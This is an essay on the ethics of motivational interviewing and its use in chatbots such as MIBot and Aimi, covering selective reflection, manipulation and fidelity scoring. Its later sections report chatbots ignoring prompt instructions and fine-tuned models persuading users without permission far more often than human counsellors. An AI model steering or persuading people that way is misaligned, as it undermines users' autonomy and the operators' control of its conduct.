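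The evidence looks much weaker on closer inspection. *The Effectiveness of the "But-you-are-free" technique* (Fillon, Souchet and colleagues, 2023) pooled 52 experiments with 19,528 participants and found a moderate average effect of 0.44 standard deviations. But only seven studies had a low risk of bias, and in those the effect was 0.11, with a margin of error from −0.18 to 0.40. Statistical checks also suggested that very few of the published results would replicate. Alexandre Pascual, who helped to introduce the technique in 2000, co-wrote the review, so it is unlikely to be biased against it. The true effect may be small or zero, and it seems to be stronger face to face than through other channels, which is not encouraging for chatbots.

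The phrase may not have much pull in counselling either, given the neutral replies it mostly drew in the sessions about schizophrenia medication.

In the street experiments, telling people they are free to choose is a way of getting them to comply, which makes the practice look less innocent. Pascual and colleagues call it "compliance without pressure". Besides reactance, they suggest that people who feel free when they agree to something become more committed to it. A counsellor who knows this and tells Marta that it's up to her could be saying so to get her to comply.

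In his and Rollnick's replies to practitioners, Miller says that autonomy is a fact, not something a counsellor can give, because people make their own choices whether or not anyone acknowledges it. This seems right as far as it goes. Saying something true because it will help is not dishonest, as long as the speaker will accept either answer. But the claim that the choice is the client's is less clearly true when a court has sent the client to treatment. Lundahl and Burke's model reply to someone who objects to a list of required classes includes the words "I respect your right to choose". The client can refuse to go, but an honest counsellor would also mention the consequences of refusing.

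A counsellor can also name a choice in a way that makes it a threat. Lundahl and Burke give a bad example in which the counsellor tells the same client that it is their call whether to mess up their life even more.

### Whether amplified reflection is honest

Amplified reflection is harder to defend. SAMHSA tells counsellors to reflect the client's statement accurately, then explains in the next sentence that an amplified reflection overstates the client's view, which can nudge them towards the other side. A reflection can't be accurate and overstated at once. When the counsellor says to Marta, "So nothing else could ever help you relax", the counsellor doesn't believe it or think Marta does, and hopes she will disagree. This relies on the same contrariness that the rest of the method tries not to provoke.

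SAMHSA also recommends "agreement with a twist", and its example is more extreme. A drinker says he can't imagine who he would be without drinking, and the counsellor tells him that he has to keep drinking no matter what it does to his health. SAMHSA says to deliver this without sarcasm, but in writing it is difficult to read as anything other than sarcastic, and a text chatbot has no tone of voice to soften it.

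Practitioners have several replies, one of which is that every reflection is a guess the client is free to correct. SAMHSA tells counsellors to be open to being wrong and to ask after a summary whether they have left anything out, and Lundahl and Burke find that an inaccurate reflection does no harm if the counsellor is sincere. This is a good defence of ordinary complex reflections, where the counsellor is trying to be right, but it doesn't cover statements the counsellor makes in order to be corrected.

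A practitioner asked Miller and Rollnick whether there was a tension between promoting clients' well-being and supporting their autonomy, and whether counsellors were often just disguising advice. Rollnick answered, "That tension is for real," but added that he wouldn't feel the need to disguise anything. He would work hard at the relationship, ask permission, give the advice openly and listen to what the person thought of it.

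His answer suggests that a counsellor should reflect only what the person might actually mean. This rule allows "Nothing has helped so far" if Marta has implied it, but not "nothing could ever help". The other responses in the table can all be sincere. None of the experiments above tested amplified reflection separately, so there is no evidence that dropping it would make the method less effective.

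### When the person declines to change

Sometimes the person has thought about it and doesn't want to change. Miller says this is a problem only if someone expects the counsellor to make them change, which can't be done anyway. SAMHSA's principle is that something is not a change goal until the client says so. If Marta decides she likes her evenings as they are and will live with the bills, the counsellor can reflect that decision, tell her it is hers to make, and offer to talk again if she wants to.

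For people who keep rejecting every suggestion, Miller describes "coming alongside", in which the counsellor agrees that perhaps no change will be acceptable. For example, the counsellor might tell a smoker that smoking may be so important to them that they need to continue whatever the consequences. Miller concedes this somewhat resembles paradoxical intention, a therapy technique in which people are told to do what they want to stop doing, but he says the counsellor is only repeating the truth the client has told them. He also remarks that things sometimes improve once the counsellor stops struggling. But a counsellor who comes alongside for that reason is still struggling to change the client.

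Rollnick prefers to stop trying to promote change, say how he feels about the situation, ask how the client feels, and perhaps suggest a break from counselling.

Either approach requires a counsellor who can accept whatever answer the client gives. Miller says he avoided the evoking part of MI with his own children, and avoids it with his wife, because he is not detached enough from how things turn out for them.

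## Whether steering by a person's own words respects autonomy

Marta had supplied every item in the counsellor's summary of their first conversation, but the counsellor chose which ones to repeat with a particular outcome in mind. Defenders of MI hold that this leaves the decision to her. Critics, including a philosopher who has written about the method with Miller, think such selective repetition can amount to manipulation.

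### Why its founders think it does

The defence starts from the claim, made by Miller and Rollnick (2009) in *Ten Things that Motivational Interviewing Is Not*, that MI draws out a person's own arguments for change and doesn't impose anyone else's. They add that the method can't manufacture motivation in someone who has none of their own. Their 2013 textbook goes further, saying that MI has nothing to work with if the change doesn't fit anything the client values or wants to achieve. If that is right, a counsellor can't steer Marta towards a change she doesn't already partly want, because there would be no change talk to reflect.

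The decision also stays with the client. In Miller and Rollnick's answers to practitioners, Miller says that autonomy is a fact and that he sees no conflict between it and eliciting change talk, since change talk consists of the person's own motivations and ideas. The 2009 article extends the point about autonomy to an extreme case, citing the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl for the claim that even in the concentration camps nobody could take away a person's choice of how to be.

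If nobody can ever remove a person's power to choose, then the medical director who told the executive to shut up didn't remove it either, and honouring autonomy would not distinguish MI from the confrontation it replaced. Critics usually mean a different kind of autonomy, one that other people can interfere with. *Between Reason and Coercion* (Blumenthal-Barby, 2012) describes autonomy as shaping one's own life in ways one finds valuable, as opposed to living mindlessly or by other people's agendas.

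A better argument compares MI with the alternatives. In *On the Ethics of Motivational Intervention* (1994), Miller calls MI a middle way between passivity and coercion that works by making people notice where their behaviour conflicts with something they value more deeply. A counsellor who helps Frankfurt's unwilling addict in this way strengthens the desire that the addict herself sides with. Saying nothing would leave her using the drug, and lecturing her would probably make her argue back.

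In the same article, Miller says he thinks the complaint that MI is "manipulative" mixes a description with a judgement. The description could mean that MI succeeds in changing behaviour, that it does so in people who haven't asked to change, or that it works through processes they can't readily see. The first is true of any worthwhile treatment, and the second is true of much of public health. The third is more troubling, because Marta could leave her session without realising that the counsellor had been choosing among her words.

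Miller and Rollnick write openly that the counsellor responds selectively to change talk, though the counsellor may not tell the client so in the session. They add that Carl Rogers would have found the idea abhorrent. But Miller (2012), in *Equipoise and Equanimity in Motivational Interviewing*, recalls that Rogers's student Truax analysed transcripts of Rogers's own counselling in 1966 and found that Rogers responded selectively too, although he was unaware of it and denied it. If even Rogers steered his clients, that is some reason to prefer a counsellor who knows where she is steering, though it doesn't make every direction acceptable.

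Two psychologists replied to Miller's 1994 article. Withers (1995), in *Motivational interviewing: A special ethical dilemma?*, questioned whether the ethical issues differed from those of any other psychological treatment, and suggested separating the goals of therapy from its means. Seager treated the dispute as a new form of an old conflict. Miller (1995), in *The ethics of motivational interviewing revisited*, answered that a method is difficult to judge apart from its goals and setting. This seems right, but it is also a concession, because somebody then has to judge the goal and the method offers no way to do so.

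### Which changes a counsellor may aim for

Legal scholar Isra Black and philosopher Lisa Forsberg make the most developed case on this point in *Ethical challenges in the Applications of Motivational Interviewing in HIV Care* (2020). They argue that neither respect for autonomy nor compassion, both part of the spirit of MI, is enough to stop someone from using MI to sell things or to get migrants to go along with their own deportation.

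As a test of whether MI is acceptable, respect for autonomy permits too much. A bookmaker could use MI to encourage a customer who loves thrills to place bets that might win a fortune but will probably lose. He would be helping the customer do what she wants, but most people would still be uneasy. The test can also rule out steering that is acceptable. Black and Forsberg think a counsellor may steer someone with HIV towards telling the people he might infect, even if he would rather not tell them.

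Compassion would stop the bookmaker, who is after the customer's money, but not a kind oncologist who wrongly believes that another cycle of chemotherapy is best for a patient and uses MI to persuade her to have it.

Requiring both compassion and respect for autonomy doesn't help when they conflict. Suppose the oncologist is right about the chemotherapy and the patient has autonomously decided to refuse it. Using MI to get her consent would be paternalism, which means failing to respect someone's autonomy for their own good. Compassion is a reason to steer her and autonomy is a reason not to, and Black and Forsberg find nothing in the spirit of MI that ranks one above the other.

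A defender could reply that the patient's refusal settles the matter, on SAMHSA's principle that nothing is a change goal until the client says so. That principle would rule out the oncologist's steering, but it would allow the bookmaker's, since his customer is willing. Miller himself doesn't follow it when the client is a drunk driver, whom he is inclined to steer for other people's sake.

Black and Forsberg conclude that the justification has to come from outside the method. Someone has to weigh the expected benefit to the client and to others, how far the conversation is likely to respect autonomy, and how the setting affects both. They don't want to leave this judgement to individual practitioners or institutions. With a chatbot, the operator typically makes it alone, for every user, before the first conversation. Black and Forsberg also argue that MI should be compared with the realistic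 alternatives rather than with an ideal. Those alternatives are the usual treatment, each practitioner's discretion or doing nothing, and any of them may be worse.

### Whether selecting a person's words can manipulate them

If MI worked only when the change fitted the person's values, a bad choice of target would do little harm. Black and Forsberg doubt that MI is limited in this way, and they also think the condition is easy to meet. For example, Marta wants some savings by the summer. Giving up online shopping is consistent with that, but so is taking a second job or never visiting her sister.

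Their doubt about the mechanism goes back to their 2014 article on asking bereaved families to consent to organ donation. They suggested that reinforcing any remark in favour of a change might influence behaviour, whether or not it expressed a core value. Counsellors learn to recognise change talk by whether it favours the change, so a passing remark about the cost of parcels counts as well as a deep regret. Sometimes the deeper value comes from the counsellor, as it did for Niklas, the retired workman in Maagaard and Nielsen's study.

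Black and Helgason (2018), in *Using motivational interviewing to facilitate death talk in end-of-life care*, describe how such steering could harm a patient. They consider using MI to encourage dying patients to tell their families that they are dying, which could spare relatives the depression and prolonged grief that often follow a death nobody prepared them for. But a patient may also have good reasons to say nothing, such as an estranged family. If the counsellor keeps returning to the reasons for telling and never dwells on the reasons against, the patient may decide without properly considering reasons that could have changed the decision. Black and Helgason follow the political theorist T. M. Wilkinson in defining manipulation as intentional conduct that infringes someone's autonomy by subverting and insulting their powers of decision.

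Much of this argument is empirical, and the support for it is uneven. Glynn and Moyers's experiment showed that counsellors can shift the balance of what people say, but there is much weaker evidence that this shift changes what people do. That is a problem for critics, because their worry is serious only if the technique is fairly powerful. Defenders who credit the technique with changing behaviour also have a problem, because they can't then reassure people that it has little effect on them.

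Hardly any evidence bears directly on whether MI can move people towards something they don't value, but Miller gives a reason to think it can. In his 2012 paper he says that people who find themselves arguing, without obvious coercion, for a position on something that matters to them are likely to move towards that position. He cites Bem's self-perception theory and Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, both of which hold that people adjust their beliefs to fit what they have said and done. Neither mechanism requires people to have held the position already, which is hard to reconcile with his and Rollnick's claim that MI can't manufacture motivation.

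However, many clients of skilled counsellors don't change, as one would expect if MI depended on values they already held. Black and Helgason accept this as some evidence, but say it doesn't show that nobody was manipulated. They add that it would be hard to tell whether a particular person was manipulated without knowing what that person valued before the conversation. Researchers could test whether MI depends on existing values by recording people's values first, then checking whether it influences only those whose values support the intended change. If it also influenced the others, MI would lack its built-in safeguard against manipulation.

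Whether a counsellor undermines a person's decision by playing down some reasons probably depends on how well the person already knows them. Miller and Rollnick describe ambivalent clients as stuck between reasons for and against change that cancel each other out. A man who has been drinking for twenty years doesn't need a counsellor to remind him that he enjoys it. But a patient who learned last week that she is dying may not have thought through the reasons for keeping it to herself, and if the counsellor passes over them, she may never consider them.

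Miller and his critics have begun to work through these objections together. Forsberg, Forsberg and Miller (2025) answer theoretical and methodological criticisms in *What's wrong with motivational interviewing?* and say they plan a second article on the ethical ones. Forsberg's research plan for September 2025, *The Ethics of Motivational Interviewing*, lists that article among its intended results, along with another on manipulation and a short book. The article on the ethical criticisms doesn't appear to have come out by December 2026.

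### Between argument and coercion

The word "manipulation" is part of the trouble, because bioethicists have mostly used it for all influence that falls between rational persuasion and coercion. Blumenthal-Barby objects that this makes a professor who offers extra credit for attending a lecture guilty of manipulating her students. She replaces the category with two others. Reason-bypassing influence works without engaging a person's reasoning, often without their noticing, as when a doctor describes an operation by its survival rate instead of its death rate. Reason-countering influence works through feelings, desires or social pressure, and people usually notice it. She treats leaving out information or options as a separate category, and allows one act to belong to several.

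MI involves several kinds of influence. When the counsellor asks Marta why her rating is a five and not a two, Marta has to think of reasons, and they are real ones. This is close to rational persuasion, except that she is persuading herself. Connecting the unopened jacket with her missed Easter visit stirs up regret, which is reason-countering in Blumenthal-Barby's sense, though the regret is fitting. The summary leaves out the fun, and this omission bypasses reasoning to the extent that Marta doesn't notice it. If saying things aloud changes people through self-perception, that part bypasses reasoning too. None of this comes near coercion unless someone else, such as a court, has attached a penalty to refusing.

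Blumenthal-Barby doesn't think the category decides whether an influence is acceptable. To find out whether it threatens autonomy, she would ask:

- whether it blocks the person's options or makes them much more costly
- whether the person knows that someone is influencing them, and how
- what they think of being influenced in that way, or would think if they knew

Marta's options stay open. She probably knows that her counsellor hopes she will shop less, but not how the questions and summaries work. It is harder to say what she would think of them, because that depends on how they are described to her. Blumenthal-Barby notices this in the survival-rate case. A patient might object on learning that her doctor picked the figure to get her consent, but accept it on learning that the doctor didn't want to frighten her. Marta might likewise be glad to hear that her counsellor kept returning to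 what she cared about, and less glad to hear that the counsellor skipped whatever would have made her hesitate, though both descriptions would be accurate.

How acceptable steering is also depends on the relationship. Few people mind a shopkeeper arranging a display so that customers see the expensive things first, because they expect that of shops. The same trick is worse coming from a doctor, from whom they expect openness, reasons and support for their autonomy. By that standard, a counsellor has less licence than a salesman to choose what to draw attention to. A salesman who used MI would also be doing something wrong, because his attentive manner would lead customers to trust him as they would someone on their side.

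The natural remedy is to tell people that they are being steered. Black and Helgason would allow steering towards disclosure, all things considered, if the counsellor is open about both aims and methods and the patient consents. They aren't certain that consent would make any remaining manipulation acceptable. Openness might also weaken the method. Someone who knows that the counsellor is trying to draw out reasons could attribute her answers to the prompting, which would weaken the effect of self-perception. If MI worked noticeably worse with informed clients, some of its usual effect must depend on clients not knowing about the steering. Much of the objection would disappear if it worked just as well with them.

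### Whose interests the conversation serves

Miller and Rollnick do set one firm limit. In 2009 they wrote that it would be unethical to use MI to sell a product, fill private treatment beds or get people's consent to take part in research. They returned to the subject in *Non-Ethical Practice of MI*, after a member of their network of trainers forwarded a job advertisement from a diamond company that wanted a motivational interviewer to help it understand how to motivate customers. They replied that the method is for people whose main concern is the client's well-being and is "never to be used with the intention of selling products". They also ruled out using it to get people to do anything that benefits the provider. *When LLM Therapists Become Salespeople* (2025), which tests whether language models can tell ethical uses of MI from unethical ones, dates the statement to 2016.

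The founders' rule against using motivational interviewing (MI) when the practitioner stands to gain is a good one, but it covers less than it seems to. It rules out use by a bookmaker but not by an oncologist who gains nothing from the patient's decision. Taken literally, it is also too strict, because a clinic that charges by the session benefits whenever a client decides to come back. Nobody enforces the rule, since the founders never trademarked MI and anyone may claim to practise it. If MI could work only through a person's own values, it could not persuade anyone to buy a diamond they didn't want, and the founders would have less need to forbid using it that way.

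The anthropologist E. Summerson Carr has studied how MI practitioners talk about power. In an interview with Ilana Gershon about *Working the Difference*, her book on MI, Carr describes the method as a union of behaviourism and Rogers's client-centred counselling, two American schools that had been at odds for decades. MI takes reinforcement from behaviourism and respect for the client from Rogers. Carr also argues that MI translates American ideas of democratic government into therapy, with the two parties talking as partners and the client making up her own mind.

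Carr thinks the change from older addiction treatment is profound. She had studied programmes in which staff treated clients as being in denial, and measured recovery by how closely clients' descriptions of themselves came to match the staff's. Those staff often controlled access to housing and food. In MI, the client's view and the counsellor's become two ways of seeing a problem, which gives both of them more freedom. But she says this does not "magically level the playing field", and suspects that it feels better mainly to the professional. A counsellor who talks like a partner still decides what to reflect, and the client may be less likely to notice this in a friendlier conversation.

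In *Target behaviour?*, Smith and Kyriacou (2025) draw on one author's practice in British social work with children and families to question whether MI can assume that clients are autonomous when poverty and inequality are widespread. A mother may talk sincerely about wanting a calmer home but have no money to move out of one room. A conversation only about her motivation can leave her responsible for circumstances she didn't choose. The article is a reflection on practice and doesn't measure outcomes, but it identifies a problem that the argument about manipulation leaves out. A counsellor can reflect a person's reasons fairly and still focus on motivation when the obstacle is money or housing.

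### Staying neutral

The founders of motivational interviewing have an alternative for cases where a counsellor shouldn't steer, which Miller calls equipoise. It is a deliberate decision not to tip the balance, and he asks counsellors to choose consciously between it and steering. His clearest case for neutrality, which he used in his 1983 article, is someone deciding whether to have children. He leans a little towards steering a teenager who is unsure about using condoms. He is quite sure he would steer a man injecting heroin mixed with methamphetamine, a soldier who plays Russian roulette in his spare time and a sex offender who is considering new victims. He admits to an urge to shout "Get out!!" when someone is deciding whether to leave a violent partner, but he regards this as a moral choice and would ordinarily stay neutral.

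For cases where it is unclear whether to steer a client, Miller recommends a test from Theresa Moyers. The counsellor imagines a waitress who works ten hours a day on her feet and whose taxes help pay the counsellor's salary, and asks whether she would be happy for the counsellor to have no opinion. The test works for a client who drives drunk, but it measures what the public would want for its money rather than what respects the client. A waitress with strong views about who should have children, for example, might want the counsellor to steer clients heavily on that decision.

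Black and Forsberg decide whether to steer clients by weighing the likely benefit and the risk to others. They would steer clients towards taking medication that prevents or treats HIV, because it so clearly helps both the client and the community. If a client kept missing doses, they would consider treating the choice as an open question, because missed doses can lead to drug resistance. They would also steer clients with HIV towards telling anyone they might infect. They would generally stay neutral about telling family and friends who are not at risk of infection, because the news can bring rejection and, in some places, violence.

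The usual tool for neutral counselling is the decisional balance, in which the counsellor draws out the good and bad sides of changing and of staying the same, and gives each equal attention. Benjamin Franklin described a version of it in a 1772 letter advising Joseph Priestley on a hard decision. He divided a sheet of paper into "Pro" and "Con", added to it over three or four days, and struck out opposing reasons that seemed to weigh the same. In a counselling session, Miller says, the counsellor has to balance everything they ask about, affirm, reflect and summarise. Marta would hear about the one hour of the day that is hers as often as about the jacket in the hall.

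Neutral counselling is difficult to do well, and Black and Helgason consider mistakes in it more serious than mistakes in steering. They still think neutrality is preferable in principle for conversations about telling the family. But a counsellor who promises neutrality and then steers the patient anyway also violates the patient's autonomy, so they conclude that open steering may be better for counsellors who can't stay neutral.

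Neutrality can also hinder change. Black and Helgason note that Miller and Rose expect this when ambivalent people explore both sides equally. Several experiments support them. In 2005 Collins and Carey randomly assigned 131 college students who drank riskily to weigh the pros and cons with an interviewer, to weigh them on paper or to do neither, and found no difference in drinking two weeks or six months later. The next year, Carey and colleagues reported that in a trial with 509 heavy drinkers, MI alone reduced drinking, but MI with a decisional balance did no better than the control conditions. The researchers thought the exercise had reminded the students of what they liked about drinking.

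Nenkov and Gollwitzer (2012) found that the effect of considering the good and bad consequences of pursuing a goal depends on whether people have already decided to pursue it. In four experiments using goals from people's own lives, those who were still deciding became less committed, and those who had already decided became more committed, perhaps because they were defending their choice. In the one experiment that followed people over time, the change in commitment predicted how much they then did towards the goal. This pattern fits an earlier trial at a fitness centre, where members who weighed the pros and cons of continuing in a telephone exercise kept up their attendance better than those who didn't.

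People can become less committed without deciding badly. Someone who feels less sure after a fair hearing of both sides may see the matter more clearly. If so, some of the commitment that MI produces depends on one side getting less of a hearing, which is close to what Black and Helgason feared. But a student who has just recalled how much fun drinking is may not be thinking more clearly. Measures of commitment and drinking can't distinguish these cases. Asking people a year later whether they were content with their decisions would help, since much of the purpose of neutral counselling is to reduce regret.

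Counsellors may be able to combine the approaches. In a 2006 study, LaBrie and colleagues had interviewers go through the pros and cons of drinking with students, then explore only the students' most important reasons for drinking less. The students drank considerably less afterwards, but their condom use, which the exercise had not covered, didn't change. A counsellor who worked in this order with Marta would at least have heard what the shopping does for her before steering her.

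Nenkov and Gollwitzer's results are reassuring about Frankfurt's unwilling addict. She has already sided against her addiction, so a counsellor could probably discuss the reasons for and against quitting with her without weakening her commitment. The same discussion would probably weaken the commitment of an addict with no preference, who is also the one a counsellor has the least right to steer for his own sake.

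## How the method is built into a chatbot and checked

A human counsellor decides during the conversation which of Marta's words to repeat. A chatbot's developers make many of these decisions in advance, and they have to make more of them when they write more of the wording themselves.

### From written lines to generated ones

Bonobot, a chatbot for graduate students under stress, followed an almost entirely fixed script. In *Designing a Chatbot for a Brief Motivational Interview on Stress Management*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2019) describe how they collected and adapted 220 counsellor statements, which two therapists then sorted into questions, reflections, affirmations and information. During focusing, Bonobot asked a question and then offered a reflection, repeating this sequence four times. During evoking, it went through a question, a reflection and an affirmation six times.

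Bonobot chose a statement by looking for keywords in the student's message and using the one with the highest weight. If a student typed "I don't know if I can graduate" during evoking, the heaviest keyword was "know", and Bonobot asked, "What changes do you wish to make, if any?" That question fits the message, but it would fit almost any other message too. Reflections were harder to prepare in advance because they should return what the student has said. The therapists had labelled "It's tough being a grad student" a reflection before any student used Bonobot, so it could not return what a particular student had said. The 30 students who tried Bonobot liked its questions better than its feedback, which some found clichéd.

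Hybrid chatbots address this weakness. A group at the University of Toronto and the city's Centre for Addiction and Mental Health has built a series of them for smokers, most of them called MIBot. *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot for Moving Smokers* (Ali, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) summarises the series. In the versions that Andrew Brown and colleagues published in 2023, the developers wrote the open questions and a language model wrote a reflection on each answer. For comparison, a simpler version asked five scripted questions and replied to each answer with little more than "Thank you". The last hybrid version, v5.2, added follow-up questions and branches.

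The developers of a hybrid know roughly where each conversation will go, and the reflections can still be about the person. But developers can't script a question about something they didn't foresee, and Ali and colleagues came to think the script was getting in the way. They dropped it for MIBot v6.3A, which they tested in November 2024. All its replies come from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model.

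### One turn with MIBot

Ali and colleagues published a conversation in which a smoker, stressed by the idea of quitting, types "what will i do with my hand". The program sends GPT-4o this message, the conversation so far, and a page of standing instructions called the counsellor prompt. GPT-4o then drafts a reply, in this case reflecting that the smoker's hands have got used to holding something and asking what else might keep them busy.

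A separate copy of GPT-4o, called the moderator, then checks the draft against up to five recent exchanges. It labels the draft as normal, encouraging self-harm, or evoking sustain talk. If it flags a problem, the program discards the draft and has GPT-4o write another, up to five times. In the study of 106 smokers, the program always produced an acceptable reply within four attempts.

The sustain-talk label is meant for replies that openly encourage the person to carry on as they are, and the moderator's instructions exempt neutral reflections. This sensibly guards against a chatbot telling a smoker to have a cigarette. It would probably also block Miller's "coming alongside", so MIBot can reflect a smoker's doubts but may be unable to agree that smoking is too important to them to give up.

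Another copy of GPT-4o flags users who deliberately take the conversation off topic, but not when their intent is unclear. The team used it to find participants who weren't taking the study seriously. One more copy checks whether the user or MIBot is trying to end the conversation. If so, MIBot summarises the conversation and asks whether the user would like to continue. The smoker in the published conversation said yes and asked which products help people quit.

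The counsellor prompt began as three lines telling GPT-4o that it was a skilled MI counsellor whose job was to help smokers resolve their ambivalence. Engineers and clinicians then read transcripts of its conversations with simulated smokers and with researchers acting as smokers, and revised the prompt to correct what they disliked:

- It wrote too much, which sounded unnatural and could overwhelm people.
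- Its vocabulary was too difficult for some users.
- It assumed things about how much the person smoked before they had told it.
- It went straight to smoking without any friendly conversation first.
- It started planning too early.

The last fault took the most instruction to correct. The final prompt lists signs that someone may be ready to plan, such as more change talk, less sustain talk and questions about what happens next. When these signs appear, MIBot should ask whether there is anything else to discuss, summarise the conversation, and get permission before it mentions a plan. If the person hesitates, it should go back to evoking.

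A model may not follow the instructions in its prompt. MIBot's prompt includes instructions not to talk more than the client and never to use phrases such as "It sounds like". In the published conversation, MIBot uses that phrase more than once. When the smoker types "home decor", MIBot answers with 50 words.

### Dividing the work or retraining the model

A model given a single long prompt has to judge how far the conversation has got, choose a technique and write the reply all at once, and models tend to follow their instructions less closely as a conversation grows longer. *Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* (Shenoi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Aimi, a generative chatbot from Singapore and Zurich that divides this work into separate requests to Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta. In one request, the model judges whether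 the conversation has met the goals of its current stage. If it has, the program moves to the next stage, in the order engaging, focusing, evoking and planning. In another, the model plans a response using techniques suited to that stage. It then writes the reply. If a user starts to doubt the goal during planning, the program returns to evoking.

Before anyone talks to Aimi, its operator fills in a document specifying the target behaviour, the intended users and any guidelines to follow. If someone in a session about exercise mentions stress at work, Aimi acknowledges it and steers the conversation back to exercise. A human counsellor might instead ask whether the job is why the person never exercises, or whether they would rather talk about the job.

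Other developers change the model itself. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) wanted to build Chinese MI chatbots but had no large collection of Chinese MI sessions, so they had GPT-4 rewrite 2,040 ordinary counselling conversations in the style of MI. They used 2,000 of these to fine-tune, or further train, three small open models. To keep the cost down, they trained a small set of added parameters and left most of the original model unchanged. On the remaining 40 conversations, the fine-tuned models' wording was closer to the counsellor's replies than the original models' wording was. But GPT-4 had also written those replies, so the models were learning GPT-4's version of MI.

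### Counting what each side says

Researchers normally measure fidelity, meaning how closely a conversation keeps to the standards of MI, by coding transcripts. The two main manuals are the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC), which covers both speakers, and the shorter Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI), which covers only the counsellor. Coders divide the conversation into utterances, each a complete thought, and label each one. They also rate the whole session for qualities such as empathy.

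Suppose Marta tries a chatbot to talk about her shopping. It asks, "What's been on your mind about it?" (*question*). She answers, "I'm sick of the parcels" (*change talk*), "but it's the only fun I have" (*sustain talk*). The chatbot replies, "You're tired of the parcels, and you need some fun" (*reflection*), and asks, "What would you like instead?" (*question*). "I want some savings by the summer," she says (*change talk*).

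The chatbot replies, "The savings matter to you" (*reflection*). It adds, "You should delete the apps" (*advice without permission, inconsistent with MI*). Marta says, "I've tried that, and I can't stick to it" (*sustain talk*). The chatbot answers, "Deleting them hasn't lasted, and you still want the savings" (*reflection*). It adds, "What you try next is up to you" (*emphasising choice, consistent with MI*). Marta says, "I'm willing to leave my phone downstairs" (*change talk*).

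The chatbot made seven utterances: three reflections, two questions, one statement about choice and one piece of unsolicited advice. Marta made three statements in favour of change and two against it.

| Measure | Formula | Marta's conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of counsellor utterances consistent with MI | consistent ÷ (consistent + inconsistent) | 6 ÷ 7 = 86% |
| Reflection-to-question ratio | reflections ÷ questions | 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 |
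| Share of change talk | C ÷ (C + S) | 3 ÷ 5 = 60% |

C is the number of change talk utterances and S is the number of sustain talk utterances. Reflections and questions count as consistent with motivational interviewing, while greetings and other neutral remarks are normally excluded from the calculation. Under the MITI, a reflection-to-question ratio of 1 is fair and 2 is good.

Ali and colleagues calculated these scores for MIBot's conversations with smokers and for a public collection of counselling demonstrations from the internet, which other researchers had sorted into 155 good transcripts and 104 poor ones.

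| Average score | MIBot | Good human transcripts | Poor human transcripts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consistent with MI | 98% | 92% | 48% |
| Reflections per question | 1.3 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Share of change talk | 59% | 53% | 23% |

MIBot does well on these figures, though they slightly overstate its performance. The standard formula counts only open questions as consistent, whereas Ali and colleagues counted all questions. They say that closed questions were rare in both MIBot's conversations and the good human ones, so the difference is probably small. The human transcripts also covered other habits, such as drinking, and were largely demonstrations, so their share of change talk is not a fair measure of how much a human counsellor would draw from the same smokers. Smokers rated MIBot lower than its fidelity score would suggest, giving it 42 out of 50 for empathy on a questionnaire on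 which nurses in another study averaged 46.

### A model as the marker

Coding by hand is slow, so Ali and colleagues automated it. Their coder, AutoMISC, again uses GPT-4o, which splits the transcript into utterances and labels each one using up to five preceding turns as context. To check its labels, two MI experts and two engineering students labelled the 821 utterances in ten of MIBot's transcripts by hand.

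They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two coders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Between AutoMISC and the two experts, kappa was 0.63 and 0.58 for the counsellor's utterances, and 0.63 and 0.69 for the client's. Kappa for every pair of coders, including the human pairs, was between 0.55 and 0.81. AutoMISC is therefore usable for averages over many conversations, but too unreliable for judging a single remark.

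The check barely tested whether AutoMISC detects a counsellor lecturing or confronting, which is where its accuracy matters most, because all ten transcripts came from MIBot, whose replies are rarely inconsistent with MI. And because GPT-4o wrote, moderated and marked the replies, the same misunderstanding of MI could affect all three steps and go undetected.

Human coders avoid that circularity, but they still produce ratios, which can leave out a good deal. Two trained students coded 30 conversations between Hu and colleagues' fine-tuned chatbots and researchers playing clients, along with 30 transcripts of human counsellors. The chatbots had reflection-to-question ratios between 1.1 and 1.3, compared with 1.4 for the humans. On another ratio, which compares remarks such as affirmations with persuading and confronting, the chatbots scored 72% to 78% and the humans 73%.

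The chatbots persuaded people without permission 2.3 to 3.8 times per conversation, compared with 1.6 times for the human counsellors, even though the chatbots' conversations were less than a third as long. By a rough calculation, they persuaded about five to eight times as often per exchange. The ratio was still similar for both groups because the chatbots also affirmed people far more often per exchange.

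### Chatbots beside human counsellors

Early language models had trouble with the people MI is meant for. In 2024 Michelle Bak and Jessie Chin, of the University of Illinois, reported that ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Llama 2 responded usefully to people who already had a goal, but often failed to recognise those who were hesitant or had no wish to change. GPT-4 did better, and in *AI-Augmented LLMs Achieve Therapist-Level Responses in Motivational Interviewing* (2025), Huang, Jiang and colleagues found that a tailored prompt reduced GPT-4's inappropriate advice, although the model remained slightly behind human therapists overall.

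Since then, developers have stopped relying on the model's judgement alone. MIBot's prompt lists signs of readiness to plan, and Aimi checks the stage of the conversation before each reply. AutoMISC's agreement with the experts on clients' statements also suggests that GPT-4o could usually tell sustain talk from change talk. None of this repeats Bak and Chin's test, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better models rather than better instructions.

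The largest comparison of models is *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues, March 2026), from an addiction clinic in Bengaluru, India. The researchers picked ten models from a public leaderboard in May 2025 and gave them a detailed prompt and 96 specially written counselling transcripts. Each model read a conversation up to a certain point, wrote the counsellor's next reply, then moved on to the next point in the original transcript. The client's lines therefore still answered the original counsellor, not the model. All ten models reached at least a fair standard on the overall ratings. Two psychiatrists tried to tell transcripts with AI replies from those with human ones and were right 56% of the time. They would have been right 67% of the time if they had labelled every transcript as AI.

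The three best models then did the same with 34 recorded sessions between a psychiatrist and patients with alcohol, tobacco or drug problems. At least 96% of the models' reflections were complex, compared with 39% of the psychiatrist's, which is just short of the MITI's standard for fair. The models made at least 2.8 reflections per question, and the psychiatrist made 1.2.

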